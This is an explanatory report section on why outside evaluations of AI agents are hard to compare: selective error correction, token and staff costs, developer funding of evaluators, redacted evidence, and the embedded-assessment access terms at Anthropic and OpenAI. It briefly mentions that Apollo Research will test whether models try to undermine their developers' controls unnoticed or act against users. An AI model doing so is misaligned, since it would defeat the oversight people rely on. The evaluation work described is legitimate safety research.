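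A company can bias its scores upward without being dishonest if it investigates only disappointing results. Suppose mistakes in a setup are equally likely to raise or lower a score by 5 points. The company will correct the low scores and leave the high ones alone, so its published scores will be 2.5 points too high on average. Some companies do look for errors in their own favour. OpenAI checked GPT-5.2 for contamination, and Cursor retested its model without access to the answers.

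Companies may also disagree about which common measure is fair. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to estimate how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate was 1.4.

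METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. If the second explanation is right, Anthropic has a commercial reason to distrust a shared index, and competitors whose models are more closely tuned have a reason to favour it.

### What a full evaluation costs, and who pays

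The cost of model use alone can make a thorough evaluation unaffordable for a small group. On the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion tokens and Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion. Terminal-Bench doesn't give dollar costs, but at an assumed average price of $1 per million tokens, they would be $6,500 and $21,600. At that price, testing ten models in three harnesses would cost $195,000, even if every model used as few tokens as Opus 5.

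ARC-AGI-3 is more expensive. ARC Prize's published costs for GPT-6 Astra add up to about $358,500 for one run at each of six effort settings in each of two harnesses. Three runs at each setting would cost more than $1 million.

Terminal-Bench gets grants for its leaderboard runs from four AI model developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai and SpaceX AI) and from the Laude Institute, which funds computer science research. Terminal-Bench publishes its data and how it handles reported faults, so outsiders can look for favouritism, and there is no sign of any. But without these grants, its team would have to find other money or test fewer models.

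Staff time is another large cost. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that each of its main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026. By August 2026, METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, which few university research groups could do.

Evaluators and companies have tried several ways of paying for this work:

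- **Free access without a fee.** METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but companies provide access and tokens, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Transluce has a similar arrangement for its work at OpenAI.
- **Direct payment by the developer.** Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years.
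- **Pooled or government funding.** As Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports, Anthropic itself thinks this would be better than paying Accenture directly.

Accenture has many other clients, so Anthropic's money may matter less to it than it would to a small nonprofit. But an evaluator that wants to keep a contract still has a reason not to upset the company paying it. Free tokens create a weaker form of the same problem, because an evaluator that lost them might be unable to afford its usual tests.

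Money also affects how noisy a score is. Anthropic points out that a model developer can reserve hardware to protect its evaluations from slow responses at busy times, which outside evaluators can't easily do. A developer and an outside evaluator could therefore follow the same protocol and still get slightly different results.

These costs are well documented, but their effect on methods is partly inferred. Evaluators who can't afford every task, harness and repetition have to cut something, and they may not all cut the same thing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports the view of Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at Hugging Face, that testing complete agents remains expensive and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare.

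### Private tasks and redacted evidence

OpenAI advises evaluators to use private or newly written tasks where possible. But if an agent scores 62% on one evaluator's private tasks and 55% on another's, readers can't tell whether the second set is harder or the second evaluator made a mistake.

To narrow down the cause of the gap without publishing their tasks, both evaluators could run a second, well-known agent in an agreed setup. If that agent also scored about 7 points lower on the second set, the tasks would probably explain the gap. This check would be less reliable if one of the agents was especially good at the kind of task in one set.

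Companies keep other evidence private too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious people, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's solution is to show this information to outside evaluators and let them publish their conclusions.

In METR's November report on Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR disclosed the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't repeat the analysis or use it as a model for their own. Cotra argues that people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgment.

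### Access terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began letting outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with two of the OpenAI agreements, Apollo Research's and Transluce's. Apollo's terms come from its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes further terms. Transluce's come from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

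| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and past transcripts |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them within set categories, and decides what falls into each | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
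| Other limits on publication | Anthropic can't veto findings | Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the evaluator can disclose about limits | Whether Anthropic made redactions and whether they affected important findings | How redactions or refused confirmations affect its conclusions | Which access requests OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions |

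OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one group outside the company's management will see the findings that aren't made public.

Anthropic's terms give METR broader access, but they don't guarantee a more informative public report. The earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but redacted nothing. METR saw much more for the November assessment, but Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from it. Evaluators with deeper access can reach better-informed conclusions, but they also see more that a company wants to keep secret.

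Groups also use different methods because they have different access. Apollo will investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' controls and whether OpenAI would notice. METR plans to look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Transluce will review how well OpenAI's own alignment tests work. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. These projects are useful, but even if all four succeed, they won't measure the same thing.

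A company can also change what an evaluator can conclude by narrowing the evaluator's access. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's pilot. As a result, Apollo may be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

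The clearest evidence that access affects comparisons comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies influenced the report, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between them.

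METR's caution is understandable, since a company ranked last might refuse to take part again. But it means that the evaluator best placed to compare companies had a reason not to. Open-weight models are the easiest to rank without worrying about future access, because anyone can download and test them. METR lists its reports on DeepSeek and Qwen models as having "no company involvement", whereas its reports on OpenAI and Anthropic models were partnerships.

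### Are these causes weakening?

The terms of access for outside evaluators are changing fastest. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings within a few months, and Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a disclosure standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. The standard should make it easier to see how independent an evaluator was, but it doesn't standardize the harness, the tasks or the budget.

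In September, Anthropic noted that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. It aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support these evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Laws that require audits could eventually make access less dependent on a company's goodwill.

Common runners have reduced the work of setting up a benchmark, but running one can cost more now that agents attempt much longer tasks. A benchmark that allows eight hours per task can use billions of tokens. Evaluators have more money than they did a year ago, but much of the new money comes from the companies they evaluate, so it helps with the cost of testing more than with independence.

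Secrecy and commercial pressure will probably grow. As models become more capable, more of the information about their abilities and safeguards could help an attacker or a competitor. Companies will probably also find it harder to accept a shared harness if they train their models more closely around their own products. However, large buyers such as governments could reverse the commercial pressure.

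Companies and research groups will keep evaluating agents for different purposes, and there is no reason to want that to change. But evaluators asking the same question about different companies often don't get the same access, which is a more avoidable problem. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Its recent work at Anthropic measured how much AI speeds up research, while its first planned assessment at OpenAI concerns behaviour during one training run, so neither can show which company's agents are safer.
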